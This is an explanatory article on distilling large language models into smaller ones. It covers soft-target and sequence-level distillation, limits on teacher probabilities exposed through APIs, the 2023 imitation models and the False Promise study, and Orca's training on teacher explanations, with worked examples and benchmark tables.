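# Training small language models on the explanations of much larger ones: the Orca approach and its effects on the cost and control of AI

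## How one language model can learn from another

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The student is usually smaller, so it costs less to run and can fit on a laptop or phone that couldn't hold the teacher. Developers routinely distill their own large language models into smaller versions. Some also train on the outputs of other companies' models, although those companies' terms of service often forbid it. This has led to a dispute about how far an owner can control what others learn from its model. Microsoft's Orca (2023) is the best-known early example of a small model trained on a larger model's written explanations as well as its answers.

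### Pretraining and fine-tuning

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called the softmax turns those scores into probabilities that add up to one. To produce text, software picks a token according to the probabilities, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text, repeating this until the text is complete.

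The model's output depends on its parameters, or weights, which are numbers, often billions of them, that training adjusts. In pretraining, the developer runs the model over a very large body of text. At each position, the training procedure takes the probability the model gave to the token that actually comes next and computes a loss equal to minus the natural logarithm of that probability. The loss is 0.69 if the probability was 0.5, and 4.6 if it was 0.01. The procedure then shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have lowered the loss.

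Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text plausibly but often doesn't give users what they want. Given a question about boiling eggs, it might produce four more questions about eggs, because web pages contain many lists of questions.

Supervised fine-tuning is the usual remedy. The developer collects prompts with good responses and continues training on them, using the same loss, until the model becomes more likely to respond that way. The loss normally covers only the response and skips the prompt, as in the standard setup that *SODA* (2026) describes. Fine-tuning takes far less text than pretraining, but somebody has to write the responses. Skilled people are slow and expensive, so a developer can have a stronger model write them instead.

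### Soft targets

The name "distillation" comes from *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, a 2015 Google paper by Hinton, Vinyals and Dean that predates today's language models. They credited an earlier version of the idea to Rich Caruana and his collaborators, who had shown in 2006 that a single small model could learn what a large ensemble (a group of models whose predictions the developer averages) had learned. The motive in both cases was practical, since a very large model or an ensemble may be the best tool for finding patterns in data but too slow to serve to many users.

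An image classifier trained in the ordinary way gives some probability to every label, including the wrong ones. For a photograph of a BMW, a good classifier gives "garbage truck" a tiny probability, but one many times larger than it gives "carrot". The human-supplied label, "BMW", contains none of this information about which things resemble each other. Hinton and his co-authors therefore trained the student to match the teacher's full set of probabilities, which they called soft targets. They found it helped to train on the correct label as well, with a smaller weight in the loss.

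When the teacher is very confident, its smaller probabilities are too close to zero to affect the loss. One handwritten 2 might have a one-in-a-million chance of being a 3 and a one-in-a-billion chance of being a 7, while another 2 might have the reverse. To make these differences count, training divides the logits of both models by a number called the temperature before applying the softmax. A temperature above 1 flattens the probabilities. At a temperature of 2, for instance, probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 become roughly 0.52, 0.28 and 0.20. After training, the student returns to a temperature of 1.

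Hinton and colleagues tested this on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the test set, and a smaller one that learned from the labels alone made 146. When the small network also had to match the large one's soft targets, it made 74. The large network had trained on shifted copies of the images and with safeguards against memorising them, while the small baseline had neither, so the comparison is not quite like for like. But that difference was part of the point, because the small network gained the benefit of those measures from the large one's probabilities, without seeing any shifted images itself.

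The researchers then removed every 3 from the student's training images. The student still classified about 87% of the 1,010 threes in the test set correctly. Most of its remaining errors came from a single parameter that made its score for "3" too low. Raising that parameter to a value chosen on the test set itself increased the figure to 98.6%. The student had learned the shape of a 3 entirely from the small probabilities that the teacher assigned to "3" on pictures of other digits.

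A third experiment, on speech recognition, measured how much soft targets can reduce the data a student needs. A model trained on the full training set correctly identified 58.9% of short frames of audio. A model trained on 3% of the data identified 44.5% with ordinary labels and 57.0% with soft targets. Only the student needed less data, because the teacher that supplied the soft targets had trained on the full set.

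### The loss and an example

In a language model the "labels" are the tokens of the vocabulary, and the model makes a fresh prediction at every position in the text. Write q(a) for the teacher's probability that the next token is a, and p(a) for the student's. Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, give the soft-target loss at one position as

L = −Σ q(a) ln p(a),

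where the sum runs over all tokens in the vocabulary. This is the pretraining loss with one change. Pretraining charges the student for the single token that came next, whereas here the student pays for every token in proportion to the teacher's probability for it. Adding and subtracting Σ q(a) ln q(a) splits the loss into two parts:

L = −Σ q(a) ln q(a) + Σ q(a) ln [q(a) / p(a)] = H(q) + KL(q‖p).

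H(q) is the teacher's entropy, a measure of how widely the teacher spreads its own probabilities. No change to the student can alter it. KL(q‖p) is the KL divergence from teacher to student, a measure of how far apart the two distributions are; it is zero when they agree exactly and positive otherwise. Minimising the loss therefore comes to the same thing as minimising the KL divergence. (Some later methods swap the places of teacher and student in it.)

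Suppose the text so far is "The soup was", and only three tokens are possible.

| Next token | Teacher's probability | Student's probability | Contribution to the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| hot | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.485 |
| cold | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.241 |
| salty | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.161 |

The loss is about 0.887 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. Of this, 0.802 is the teacher's entropy, the lowest value the loss can reach. The other 0.085 is KL divergence, which training can remove. At a temperature of 1, the gradient for each logit is the student's probability minus the teacher's, which is −0.2 for "hot" and +0.1 for each of the other two. Training moves each logit against its gradient, so the logit for "hot" rises and the others fall until the student's probabilities match the teacher's 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1.

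Now suppose that the developer has only the teacher's text, in which the next word is "hot". The target becomes 1 for "hot" and 0 for everything else, and the loss is −ln 0.5, or 0.693. This is lower than 0.887 because the target has changed, not because the student is closer to the teacher. The lowest possible loss is now zero, which the student reaches only by giving "hot" a probability of 1, above the teacher's 0.7. The target also leaves out the fact that the teacher gave "cold" twice the probability of "salty". *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that with such a target, the distillation loss reduces to ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the teacher's text.

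In principle, a developer could recover the teacher's word probabilities from enough sampled text. If the developer sampled the teacher's next word after "The soup was" a thousand times, about 200 samples would be "cold" and 100 "salty", and the average loss would return to 0.887. In practice, a long answer has hundreds or thousands of positions, most of them preceded by text that appears nowhere else in the training data, and the developer gets only one token at each.

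### The teacher's text as the target

The first careful comparison, in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation* (Kim and Rush, 2016), found that distillation from text alone does not always do worse than distillation from the teacher's probabilities. Kim and Rush worked on machine translation, where the best models of the day had become too large for ordinary hardware. They tried the soft-target loss at every word, which they called word-level distillation. They reasoned that a student should also match the teacher's probabilities over whole sentences, since an early mistake in a translation affects everything after it. Matching those probabilities exactly would require an infeasible sum over all possible sentences, so they replaced the teacher's distribution with a single output.

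The first step of the method is to train a teacher model. The teacher then translates every source sentence in the training set using beam search, a procedure that tracks several candidate translations at once and returns the highest-scoring one. Finally, the student trains on these translations exactly as if people had written them, without using the teacher's probabilities.

Kim and Rush acknowledged that this approximation looks poor, since a single translation accounted for an average of only 1.3% of the teacher's probability in the English–German experiments, but it worked. They scored translations with BLEU, which measures overlap with a human reference, and had each model pick the most likely word at every step. A student with 84 million parameters scored 14.7 after training on human translations, 15.4 with word-level distillation added, and 18.9 after training on the teacher's translations.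 The teacher, with 221 million parameters, scored 17.7 under the same conditions and 19.5 with beam search. The student came close to the latter score without beam search, and so ran about ten times faster. On a much smaller Thai–English dataset, the two kinds of distillation performed about equally well, and for the smallest students, combining them worked better than using either alone.

They reasoned that a small model does better to use its limited capacity for one good translation than for the teacher's whole range of possible ones. The student's probabilities fit this explanation. Its top translation held 16.9% of its probability, against 0.9% for the same network after training on human translations. Although the student translated better, it was worse at predicting how human translators write. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a given text, rose from 8.2 to 22.7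 on the human translations in the test set. A student can thus learn a way of doing a task from a teacher's text without learning most of the teacher's probability distribution. These experiments could not show how well this works on tasks more open-ended than translation.

Sequence-level distillation is now the default method when only the teacher's text is available, according to *SODA*. Developers commonly sample the teacher's responses, though, whereas Kim and Rush used beam search. Distillation from text alone is also called imitation.

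### What a teacher can supply, and the access it takes

Whether a developer can use the teacher's probabilities or only its text depends on the developer's access to the teacher. Anyone with the model's weights can run it on their own machines and read every probability. This includes the company that trained the model and, if the model is open-weight, meaning its developer has published its parameters, anyone who has downloaded it. Most of the strongest models are available only through an API, an interface that lets customers send requests to the owner's servers and receive whatever the owner chooses to return. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2025) uses the common terms "white-box" for distillation with the teacher's probabilities and "black-box" for distillation with text alone.

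Some companies offer partial access to their models' token probabilities, but this access has been shrinking. According to OpenAI's reference page *Create chat completion*, models that support the option can return the log probabilities of up to 20 of the most likely tokens at each position. These are a small part of a vocabulary of many thousands of tokens, but they usually hold most of the probability. OpenAI's newer guide, *Using GPT-6*, tells developers to remove such requests unless they set the model's reasoning effort to "none", a setting that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not have. Google's Dong (2025) announced a similar option for Gemini in *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*. J_Kvt, a developer on Google's forum, later reported in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models* that Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash returned no log probabilities, and a reply in the thread confirmed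 that the 3.X models no longer provide them. Anthropic has a compatibility layer for software written for OpenAI's interface, but its *OpenAI SDK compatibility* page states that the server ignores requests for log probabilities. A developer who wants to distil from a leading proprietary model should therefore expect to work from its text.

A student model can learn a good deal from a teacher model's text alone. In the simplest case, the text consists of answers. The developer sends prompts to the teacher, saves its responses and fine-tunes the student on them. This practice is ordinary enough that OpenAI has a setting that stores a model's outputs for use in the company's own distillation product.

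Collecting a teacher's explanations requires no more access than collecting its answers, because developers can prompt the teacher to write out its steps, as Orca's did. The long reasoning that a reasoning model produces before its final answer is harder to get. Someone who has the model's weights can read all of it, but an API may return only part. Anthropic, for example, says its native interface can return a summary of Claude's thinking.

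A teacher can also judge the student's own work, and the access this requires depends on how detailed the judgement is. Any customer of an API can request a grade or a written criticism, since both are just text. A judgement on every token is far more informative because, as Song and Zheng note, the teacher's probabilities also score the alternatives that the student did not choose. But the teacher must then compute probabilities for text that the student wrote, which generally requires access to the teacher's weights. Where OpenAI offers token probabilities, they cover only its own model's output. To work around this limit, *EvoOPD* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) collects written feedback from a text-only teacher and gives it as extra context to a stand-in teacher whose probabilities are available. This turns the comments into a training signal along the student's own attempts.

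## What copying answers alone achieved in 2023

In the spring of 2023, several university groups built small chatbots that seemed almost as good as ChatGPT, for at most a few hundred dollars each. They could do this because Meta had just released LLaMA, a family of base models with 7 to 65 billion parameters, to researchers, and someone had leaked the weights to the public within a week. LLaMA had not been trained to follow instructions, so the groups trained it to imitate text from OpenAI's models.

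### The first imitation models

Wang, Kordi and colleagues had worked out the method a few months earlier in *Self-Instruct* (2022). They wrote 175 tasks by hand, then had GPT-3, an OpenAI base model, generate new instructions from eight examples at a time. Software discarded any that closely resembled an existing instruction, and GPT-3 wrote responses to the rest, leaving about 52,000 instructions with responses. One of the researchers checked a sample of 200 and found only 58% of the responses acceptable. Even so, fine-tuning GPT-3 on this text raised its score on unfamiliar tasks, based on overlap with reference answers, from 6.8 to 39.9. A version of InstructGPT, which OpenAI had trained with human-written examples, scored 40.8.

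GPT-3 was both teacher and student here, so the gain can't have come from a stronger model's knowledge. Before fine-tuning, GPT-3 usually responded to an instruction with irrelevant, repetitive text and failed to stop. Afterwards it carried out the instruction, mostly using abilities it already had.

*Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023) used the same method with a stronger teacher, OpenAI's text-davinci-003, and a smaller student, the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA. Five of the Stanford researchers compared answers from Alpaca and its teacher without knowing which model had written which. Alpaca won 90 comparisons and the teacher won 89. The group acknowledged that the test was small and that Alpaca often made things up. For example, it named Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania, though the city lost that status in 1974.

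The boldest claim came two weeks later with LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023), a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA that researchers from several universities had fine-tuned on about 70,000 ChatGPT conversations. They took the conversations from ShareGPT, a website where users posted them, so they didn't need to query ChatGPT themselves. They claimed that Vicuna had more than 90% of ChatGPT's quality, based on GPT-4's marks for both models' answers to 80 questions on a ten-point scale. Vicuna scored 638 in total and ChatGPT 693, a ratio of 92%. But in a separate pairing, the original LLaMA scored 513 to Vicuna's 694, or 74%, even though it often failed to follow instructions at all, so a ratio of 92% on this scale doesn't mean that Vicuna had nine-tenths of ChatGPT's ability. LMSYS called the evaluation "fun and non-scientific" in a footnote to the claim, and also warned that GPT-4 was not very good at judging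 answers on coding and mathematics.

In May, *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"* (Patel and Ahmad, 2023) published a leaked memo in which a Google researcher argued that neither company had a lasting advantage over open models and that the best of these were "already largely indistinguishable from ChatGPT". Patel and Ahmad added that they disagreed. Part of the memo's evidence was Koala, a fine-tuned version of LLaMA. In *Koala* (Geng, Gudibande and colleagues, 2023), about 100 crowd workers compared the model with ChatGPT and rated it at least equal in more than half of cases. Koala's developers at Berkeley were more cautious than the memo's author. They had noticed that Koala stated falsehoods very confidently, and suspected that small models acquire a large model's confident style before its accuracy.

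### The False Promise study

Seven members of the Koala team and one new colleague tested that suspicion in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace et al., 2023). They trained a series of student models on ChatGPT's text and evaluated them using both people's preferences and tests with known answers.

The researchers built two datasets. ShareGPT-Mix was for broad imitation, an attempt to copy everything ChatGPT could do. It combined about 50,000 conversations from ShareGPT, 27,000 ChatGPT answers from a public collection of questions, and 10,000 exchanges with ChatGPT bots on the chat service Discord. The requests included essays, brainstorming, code and general questions. NQ-synthetic was for narrow imitation of a single skill, answering short factual questions. To make it, the researchers took ten questions and answers from Natural Questions, a standard test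 of facts found in Wikipedia. They repeatedly showed ChatGPT five of these and asked for similar ones until they had 6,000.

The researchers varied the base model and the amount of ChatGPT text separately. The students were GPT-2, an older OpenAI model with 1.5 billion parameters, and the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA. The text ranged from 0.3 million to 150 million tokens.

For the human evaluation, 71 crowd workers compared pairs of unlabelled answers to the same prompt, one from ChatGPT and one from a student, and chose the better one or called it a tie. Three workers rated each of the 255 prompts, and the majority decided. They judged about 70% of the best student's answers to be at least as good as ChatGPT's. The researchers wrote that the quality surprised them. But the ratings soon stopped improving as the researchers added more data.

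On three tests with known answers, however, students trained on ShareGPT-Mix did no better than their base model, and sometimes did worse. The tests were Natural Questions, MMLU (multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects) and HumanEval (short programming problems). Adding more of the same data didn't help. On Natural Questions, the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA scored 20 before fine-tuning and 15 after, while ChatGPT scored 31.

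### Why the raters were misled

One prompt in the study asked how actor-critic methods improve on REINFORCE, another way of training a system by trial and error. REINFORCE runs the system, adds up the rewards, and makes the actions that preceded high rewards more likely. This signal is noisy, since a good total may be due to luck. An actor-critic method adds a critic, which estimates the reward to expect from each situation. The system then learns from how much better or worse things went than expected, which is less noisy.

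ChatGPT's answer had an introductory paragraph, a list of differences and a summary, and its explanation of the critic's role was mostly correct. The student's answer had the same layout and the same confident tone, but every item in its list was wrong. According to one item, REINFORCE uses a separate critic for each action, but standard REINFORCE has no critic. According to another, actor-critic methods learn "the policy and actor simultaneously", but the actor is the policy. A reader who knows the subject would see these errors at once, but a crowd worker comparing two fluent answers without a reference would have little basis for judging which was correct.

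Gudibande and colleagues also measured how closely the students had copied ChatGPT's style, which the raters rewarded. On prompts that ChatGPT answered with a list, the original LLaMA also used a list 13% of the time. After training on 150 million tokens, the student did so 81% of the time, close to the 83% for ChatGPT itself when asked a second time. By GPT-4's assessment, 57% of LLaMA's answers had an authoritative tone, and the figure rose to 99% after only 20 million tokens of training.

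Using a language model as the judge didn't solve the problem. GPT-4's ratings followed the same pattern as the crowd workers', though with a somewhat stronger preference for ChatGPT. *How Far Can Camels Go?* (Wang, Ivison and colleagues, 2023) identified one likely reason by fine-tuning the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA on each of 12 datasets. Students that gave longer and more varied answers tended to win more of the comparisons GPT-4 judged, and their win rates had a correlation of 0.96 with the average number of different tokens in their answers.

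Their results also include the reverse of the actor-critic example, a student that gained competence without gaining style. Training on problems with human-written reasoning steps raised LLaMA's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 14.5 to 40.0, but the student won only 6% of its comparisons with text-davinci-003, as judged by GPT-4. The student trained on ShareGPT conversations scored 27.0 on GSM8K and won 70.5% of its comparisons. The preference scores were a poor guide to whether a student could solve problems or get facts right, though they had some value, since users may have good reason to prefer a fuller answer to a terse one.

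### Narrow and broad imitation

Narrow imitation did much better on the task it targeted. Training on 6,000 synthetic questions raised the 13-billion-parameter student's score on Natural Questions from 20 to 27, closing nearly two-thirds of the gap to ChatGPT. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues added a second narrow task, summarising text, in the revised version of *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary Language Models* (2024). They trained students on ChatGPT's summaries of passages from one collection, tested them on news articles, and scored each summary by the words it shared with a human-written one.

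| Student | Training text from ChatGPT | Natural Questions | News summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | None | 17 | 22.1 |
| LLaMA 7B | Broad | 10 | 28.7 |
| LLaMA 7B | Narrow | 22 | 29.2 |
| LLaMA 13B | None | 20 | 27.3 |
| LLaMA 13B | Broad | 15 | 30.7 |
| LLaMA 13B | Narrow | 27 | 33.6 |
| ChatGPT | – | 31 | 39.9 |

The researchers explained the difference by where a model gets its knowledge. ChatGPT had learned far more from its pretraining than LLaMA had, and a relatively tiny amount of fine-tuning text couldn't make up for that. LLaMA 13B was pretrained on about a trillion tokens, and the largest imitation dataset had 150 million, or 0.015% of that. They thought fine-tuning mainly teaches a model to bring out what it already knows. A narrow dataset can do this thoroughly for one kind of question, whereas a broad one spreads the same amount of training over everything users might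 ask.

The 6,000 questions probably worked this way. They are unlikely to have contained many of the facts that the test asked about, but they did contain thousands of examples of how to answer a short question in a few words. An answer earns credit on Natural Questions only if it exactly matches a reference, so the student probably improved mostly by making better use of facts that LLaMA already had. The same scoring rule may explain some of the damage from broad imitation, because a student that has learned to reply in conversational paragraphs can lose marks even when it has the right fact. Gudibande and colleagues suggested that a mismatch between chat data and the tests had caused the lower scores.

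Summarising fits this explanation too, since the article contains the facts and the student only needs to select and rephrase them. Broad imitation raised the 7-billion-parameter student's score by 6.6 points, almost as much as the 7.1 points gained from narrow training. The researchers described this as a slight improvement, but it is an exception to their general finding that broad imitation taught only style.

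They also warned that copying a better-informed teacher could make a student less truthful. For example, one of the questions used to start NQ-synthetic was who plays the medical examiner on *Hawaii Five-0* (Masi Oka). If the base model already connects the actor with the role, fine-tuning on this example makes it more likely to use the connection. If it doesn't, the training still pushes it towards producing the name. Over thousands of such examples, the model may learn to give a plausible name whether or not it has any basis for one. The study didn't test this directly, but it would explain the confident errors that the developers of Alpaca and Koala had seen.

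### Better base models

A larger base model improved the students on every test, but more ChatGPT text did not. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that developers of open models should work on better base models rather than take "the shortcut of imitating proprietary systems". But their smallest base model had an older design and different pretraining data, so the comparison didn't isolate the effect of size.

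Wang, Ivison and colleagues fine-tuned four base models of about 7 billion parameters on the same mixture of human-written and GPT-written examples. Average scores across six tests were 22.2 for OPT (pretrained on 180 billion tokens), 26.2 for Pythia (300 billion), 38.3 for LLaMA (one trillion) and 45.7 for LLaMA-2 (two trillion). With size and fine-tuning data held nearly constant, the student's ability depended heavily on its pretraining.

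### How far the conclusion holds

The False Promise study found that broad imitation improved none of its benchmark scores. Within weeks, Wang, Ivison and colleagues got different results using conversations from the same website, ShareGPT. Training the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA on them raised its MMLU score from 42.3 to 49.3, and its mathematics and programming scores also rose. Its score on questions in 11 languages fell from 43.2 to 30.5, probably because the data contained little besides English. In reply to the False Promise study, the researchers argued that imitation could bring significant improvements if the data covered a wide enough range of skills.

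Vicuna's developers also found gains when they trained the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on different amounts of ShareGPT data (*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, 2023).

| Model | Fine-tuning tokens | MMLU | GPT-4's mark out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | None | 35.2 | 2.74 |
| Vicuna 7B | 4.8 million | 37.3 | 5.95 |
| Vicuna 7B | 184 million | 44.1 | 6.04 |
| Vicuna 7B | 370 million | 47.1 | 6.00 |
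| GPT-3.5 | Unknown | 70.0 | 7.94 |

About 3,000 well-chosen conversations, or 4.8 million tokens, were enough for nearly all of the improvement in the marks GPT-4 gave the student. The student's MMLU score had hardly moved by then, but it kept rising as the data grew to 370 million tokens, more than twice the largest amount in the False Promise study. This supports the finding that a student learns style first and that preference scores can't measure what it learns later, but it contradicts the finding that more data doesn't help. The two groups selected different data and trained differently, so it isn't clear which difference mattered. Some of the MMLU gain may also reflect practice in answering questions directly rather than new knowledge. Even with all the data, the student closed only about a third of the gap with GPT-3.5.

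Researchers still disagree about the "superficial alignment hypothesis", the view that fine-tuning does little more than bring out what a model learned in pretraining. Its supporters point to a 2023 experiment by Zhou and colleagues, in which 1,000 examples turned a base model into a good assistant. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) called the hypothesis "at best, an over-simplification". In its tests on several generations of Llama and Mistral models, a handful of examples was enough to set the style, but performance on mathematics and multi-step questions kept improving with more examples.

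Part of the disagreement is over what it means for a model to already have an ability. In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) measured this by looking for the shortest program that gets a given model to a given score, counting any data or changed parameters the program carries. For some tasks, 151 kilobytes, about the size of one photograph, were enough for strong performance. A model fresh from pretraining typically needed megabytes or gigabytes to reach its best performance, and further training by the developer cut this by several orders of magnitude. So an ability can be present after pretraining and still take a lot of training to bring out, which would explain why scores keep rising with more examples. This doesn't mean a student can learn facts from a teacher when its own pretraining never covered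 them.

A student model that has copied only style and format can still be a good starting point for reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for reaching correct results. The 2023 study didn't examine this use. *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (2026) describes experiments on a one-billion-parameter model in which fine-tuning only had to teach the form of a worked answer, and reinforcement learning then improved the reasoning.

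Gudibande and colleagues acknowledged that they had tried only supervised fine-tuning with simple data collection, and that a teacher might also be useful in reinforcement learning. They had also trained on ChatGPT's answers as users received them, usually without detailed working. The large gain in mathematics from human-written reasoning steps suggests that this was a serious limitation. Microsoft addressed it in Orca by asking the teacher for explanations, and later student models were trained on much longer reasoning. In their 2024 version, Gudibande and colleagues kept the title and the advice to build better base models, but dropped the statement that imitation would need "an unwieldy amount" of data to close the gap. They wrote instead that imitation was useful for teaching a model to follow instructions, though it fell short of its promise in many ways.

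The study's commercial conclusion depended on how far open base models lagged behind ChatGPT. Gudibande and colleagues expected a company with a much stronger base model to keep its lead, because imitators couldn't copy the pretraining. A company that had only fine-tuned a public model on its own data would be easier to copy, since a rival could start from the same model and imitate the fine-tuning. The first company's lead shrinks whenever someone releases a better open base model. When Meta replaced LLaMA with LLaMA-2 in July 2023, Wang, Ivison and colleagues fine-tuned the new 7-billion-parameter version on the same data they had used before, and the resulting model scored 37 in mathematics, up from 25 with the original LLaMA.

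## How Orca was trained on explanations

Microsoft researchers introduced Orca in June 2023, a few weeks after the False Promise study. They also thought that small models were copying ChatGPT's style but not its reasoning. According to *A Survey on Symbolic Knowledge Distillation of Large Language Models* (2024), they blamed training text that was too scarce, too uniform, and showed little of how the teacher reached its answers. So they had the teacher explain its answers to millions of varied questions.

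### The recipe

The student was the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA, also Vicuna's base model. The questions came from FLAN-v2, a public set of exercises for teaching models to follow instructions. It merges the most popular earlier sets and adds new ways of phrasing their tasks, according to *The Flan Collection* (2023). Orca's developers used four of its five parts, leaving out the dialogues. This gave them 1,913 tasks in areas such as reading comprehension, logic, mathematics and checking claims. Each task was a set of similar questions with reference answers.

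The researchers sent every question to the teacher with a system message, a text placed before the question that gives the model general guidelines. They wrote these messages by hand to draw out careful answers, with instructions such as "think step-by-step" or "explain like I'm five". A strong model answers the same question differently under different messages, so M kinds of question and N messages give up to M × N kinds of answer. *Orca 2* (Mitra, Del Corro and colleagues, 2023), the report on Orca's successor, calls this method explanation tuning.

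Orca's developers collected about five million answers from ChatGPT and one million from GPT-4. Each training example contained a system message, a question and the model's answer. Using ordinary supervised fine-tuning, the developers trained Orca to predict the answer from the system message and question, first on ChatGPT's answers and then on GPT-4's. Within months, other developers had used the same method to train open models such as StableBeluga.

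Before Orca, *Large Language Models Are Reasoning Teachers* (2022) had proposed prompting a very large model to reason through a task's questions and fine-tuning a small model on the written reasoning, with several different explanations per question if possible. Orca applied the idea to a far wider range of tasks at once.

### One record with and without its explanation

The invented record below has the three parts of an Orca record. The last column has the same question with only the final answer.

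| Part of the record | With an explanation | Answer only |
|---|---|---|
| System message | Think step by step and justify your answer. | None |
| Question | Nadia needs 50 rolls for a party and already has 9. The bakery sells rolls in bags of 6. How many bags should she buy? | The same |
| Text the student learns to write | Nadia needs 50 − 9 = 41 more rolls. 41 ÷ 6 is about 6.8. She can't buy part of a bag, so she should round up. She should buy 7 bags. | 7 |

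Suppose the student gives "7" a probability of 0.2 when it must answer at once. The loss is 1.61, and training makes "7" more likely after this question. But the record doesn't show whether the student went wrong in the subtraction, the division or the rounding. The student could also reach 7 by a faulty method, such as rounding 6.8 to the nearest whole number. If Nadia needed 47 rolls, that method would give her six bags and leave her two rolls short.

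With the explanation, the loss has a separate term for every token. The student might give "41" a probability of 0.9 after "50 − 9 =", for a loss of 0.11, but give "up" only 0.3 after "she should round", for a loss of 1.20. Training then changes the rounding step much more than the subtraction. Mitra and colleagues argue more generally that very short answers hide what may have been a complex process, so the student has less to apply to other tasks.

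Writing out an explanation also helps the student when it is in use. A model does a fixed amount of computation for each token, so a student that answers at once must do all the arithmetic before its first word. If it writes out its working first, it can read "41" from its own text and only has to divide by 6.

However, most of the tokens in an explanation are ordinary wording. A student model can reduce much of its loss by learning phrases like "so she should", and end up imitating the style of explanations, as earlier students imitated the style of answers. It also learns the teacher's mistakes, including those in its reasoning. Researchers therefore need to test whether a student learns more from explanations than from answers.

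### Distilling Step-by-Step

A month before Orca, *Distilling Step-by-Step!* (Hsieh, Li and colleagues, 2023) reported a controlled test in which small models were trained for one task at a time. The teacher was PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters. Given about ten worked examples of a task, it wrote an answer and a short rationale for each new question. The students were T5 models, also from Google, with 220 million to 11 billion parameters.

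They treated the answer and the rationale as two separate things to learn. A tag at the start of each question told the student which of the two to write, and the total loss was

L = L(answer) + λ L(rationale),

where λ sets how much the rationales count. In use, the student received only the tag for answers, so it wrote no rationale and cost no more to run than a student that had never seen one.

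The researchers compared this with two alternatives on four tests. e-SNLI and ANLI test whether a model can tell if one statement follows from another, CommonsenseQA tests everyday knowledge, and SVAMP consists of arithmetic word problems. All students in the table have 220 million parameters and trained on the full datasets.

| What the student learned to write | e-SNLI | ANLI | CommonsenseQA | SVAMP |
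|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 88.4 | 43.6 | 62.2 | 62.6 |
| Rationale followed by answer, as one text | 88.9 | 43.5 | 61.4 | 63.0 |
| Rationale and answer, as separate tasks | 89.5 | 49.6 | 63.3 | 65.5 |

Training the student to produce rationales as a separate task improved its results on all four tests, most of all on ANLI. Since the student didn't write out its reasoning before answering, the gain must have come from what it learned in training. Rationales from a weaker teacher with 20 billion parameters helped less, raising the ANLI score to 48.2. Rationales also reduced the amount of data needed. On e-SNLI, a student trained with rationales on an eighth of the examples did better than one trained with only the answers on all of them.

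Orca's records resemble the middle row, where the explanation and the answer form one text. The benefit there was close to zero, possibly because a student this small writes poor rationales and then bases its answer on them. The result may not apply to Orca's student, which was nearly 60 times as large, but it does show that adding explanations to the training text isn't enough by itself.

Hsieh and colleagues also reported that a 770-million-parameter student outscored PaLM on ANLI after training on 80% of the data. PaLM was given only a few examples in its prompt, whereas the student had trained on thousands for that one task and could do nothing else. Orca's developers wanted a general assistant, which couldn't gain from specialising in this way.

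### Why an easier teacher came first

Orca learned from ChatGPT before it learned from GPT-4. The argument for this order comes from earlier work on image classifiers and similar networks. *Improved Knowledge Distillation via Teacher Assistant* (2019) found that a student network can do worse as the difference in size between it and its teacher grows, an effect known as the capacity gap. The paper proposed adding a network of intermediate size, the teacher assistant, which learns from the large network and then teaches the small one.

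ChatGPT had a similar intermediate role between LLaMA and GPT-4, although the student learned from ChatGPT's own answers, not from simplified versions of GPT-4's. The hope is that a student can first learn the general form of an explained answer from simpler examples, and then has less to learn from the harder ones. This order can also save money, since a weaker teacher usually costs less per answer and so can supply the larger set.

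Orca 2's training followed the same order, after a first pass over FLAN-v2's own short answers. Both sizes of Orca 2 went through all the stages, so their scores can't show how much the order contributed. *Understanding Knowledge Distillation in Post-Training* (2026) compared two ways of adding noisy, machine-written examples to a small set from human annotators. Mixing the two kinds improved the students, but training on the noisy examples first improved them more. This supports putting the best data last, whether or not the earlier data comes from an easier teacher.

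### Orca's scores

Orca's developers evaluated it mainly on tests with known answers. BIG-Bench Hard is a set of 23 difficult tasks, many of which take several steps of reasoning, and AGIEval consists of questions from exams such as the SAT and the LSAT, the American law school admission test. According to *A Survey on Symbolic Knowledge Distillation of Large Language Models*, Orca scored more than twice as high as the 13-billion-parameter Vicuna on BIG-Bench Hard and 42% higher on AGIEval. It matched ChatGPT on BIG-Bench Hard but scored lower than GPT-4.

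In November 2023, Microsoft tested Orca again alongside Orca 2 and other models. The prompts were simple and contained no worked examples. LLaMA-2-Chat is Meta's own assistant version of LLaMA-2, and MT-Bench is a set of conversations that GPT-4 scores out of ten.

| Model | BIG-Bench Hard | LSAT reading | SAT mathematics | GSM8K | MMLU | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orca 13B | 47.8 | 59.5 | 32.3 | 26.5 | 53.8 | 5.92 |
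| Orca 2 13B | 50.2 | 61.0 | 49.1 | 59.1 | 57.7 | 6.15 |
| LLaMA-2-Chat 13B | 33.9 | 38.7 | 35.0 | 25.1 | 49.1 | 6.64 |
| LLaMA-2-Chat 70B | 44.7 | 56.5 | 31.8 | 52.0 | 58.5 | 6.82 |
| ChatGPT | 55.4 | 55.4 | 65.0 | 79.4 | 68.9 | 8.01 |
| GPT-4 | 69.0 | 86.6 | 84.1 | 85.5 | 80.6 | 9.04 |

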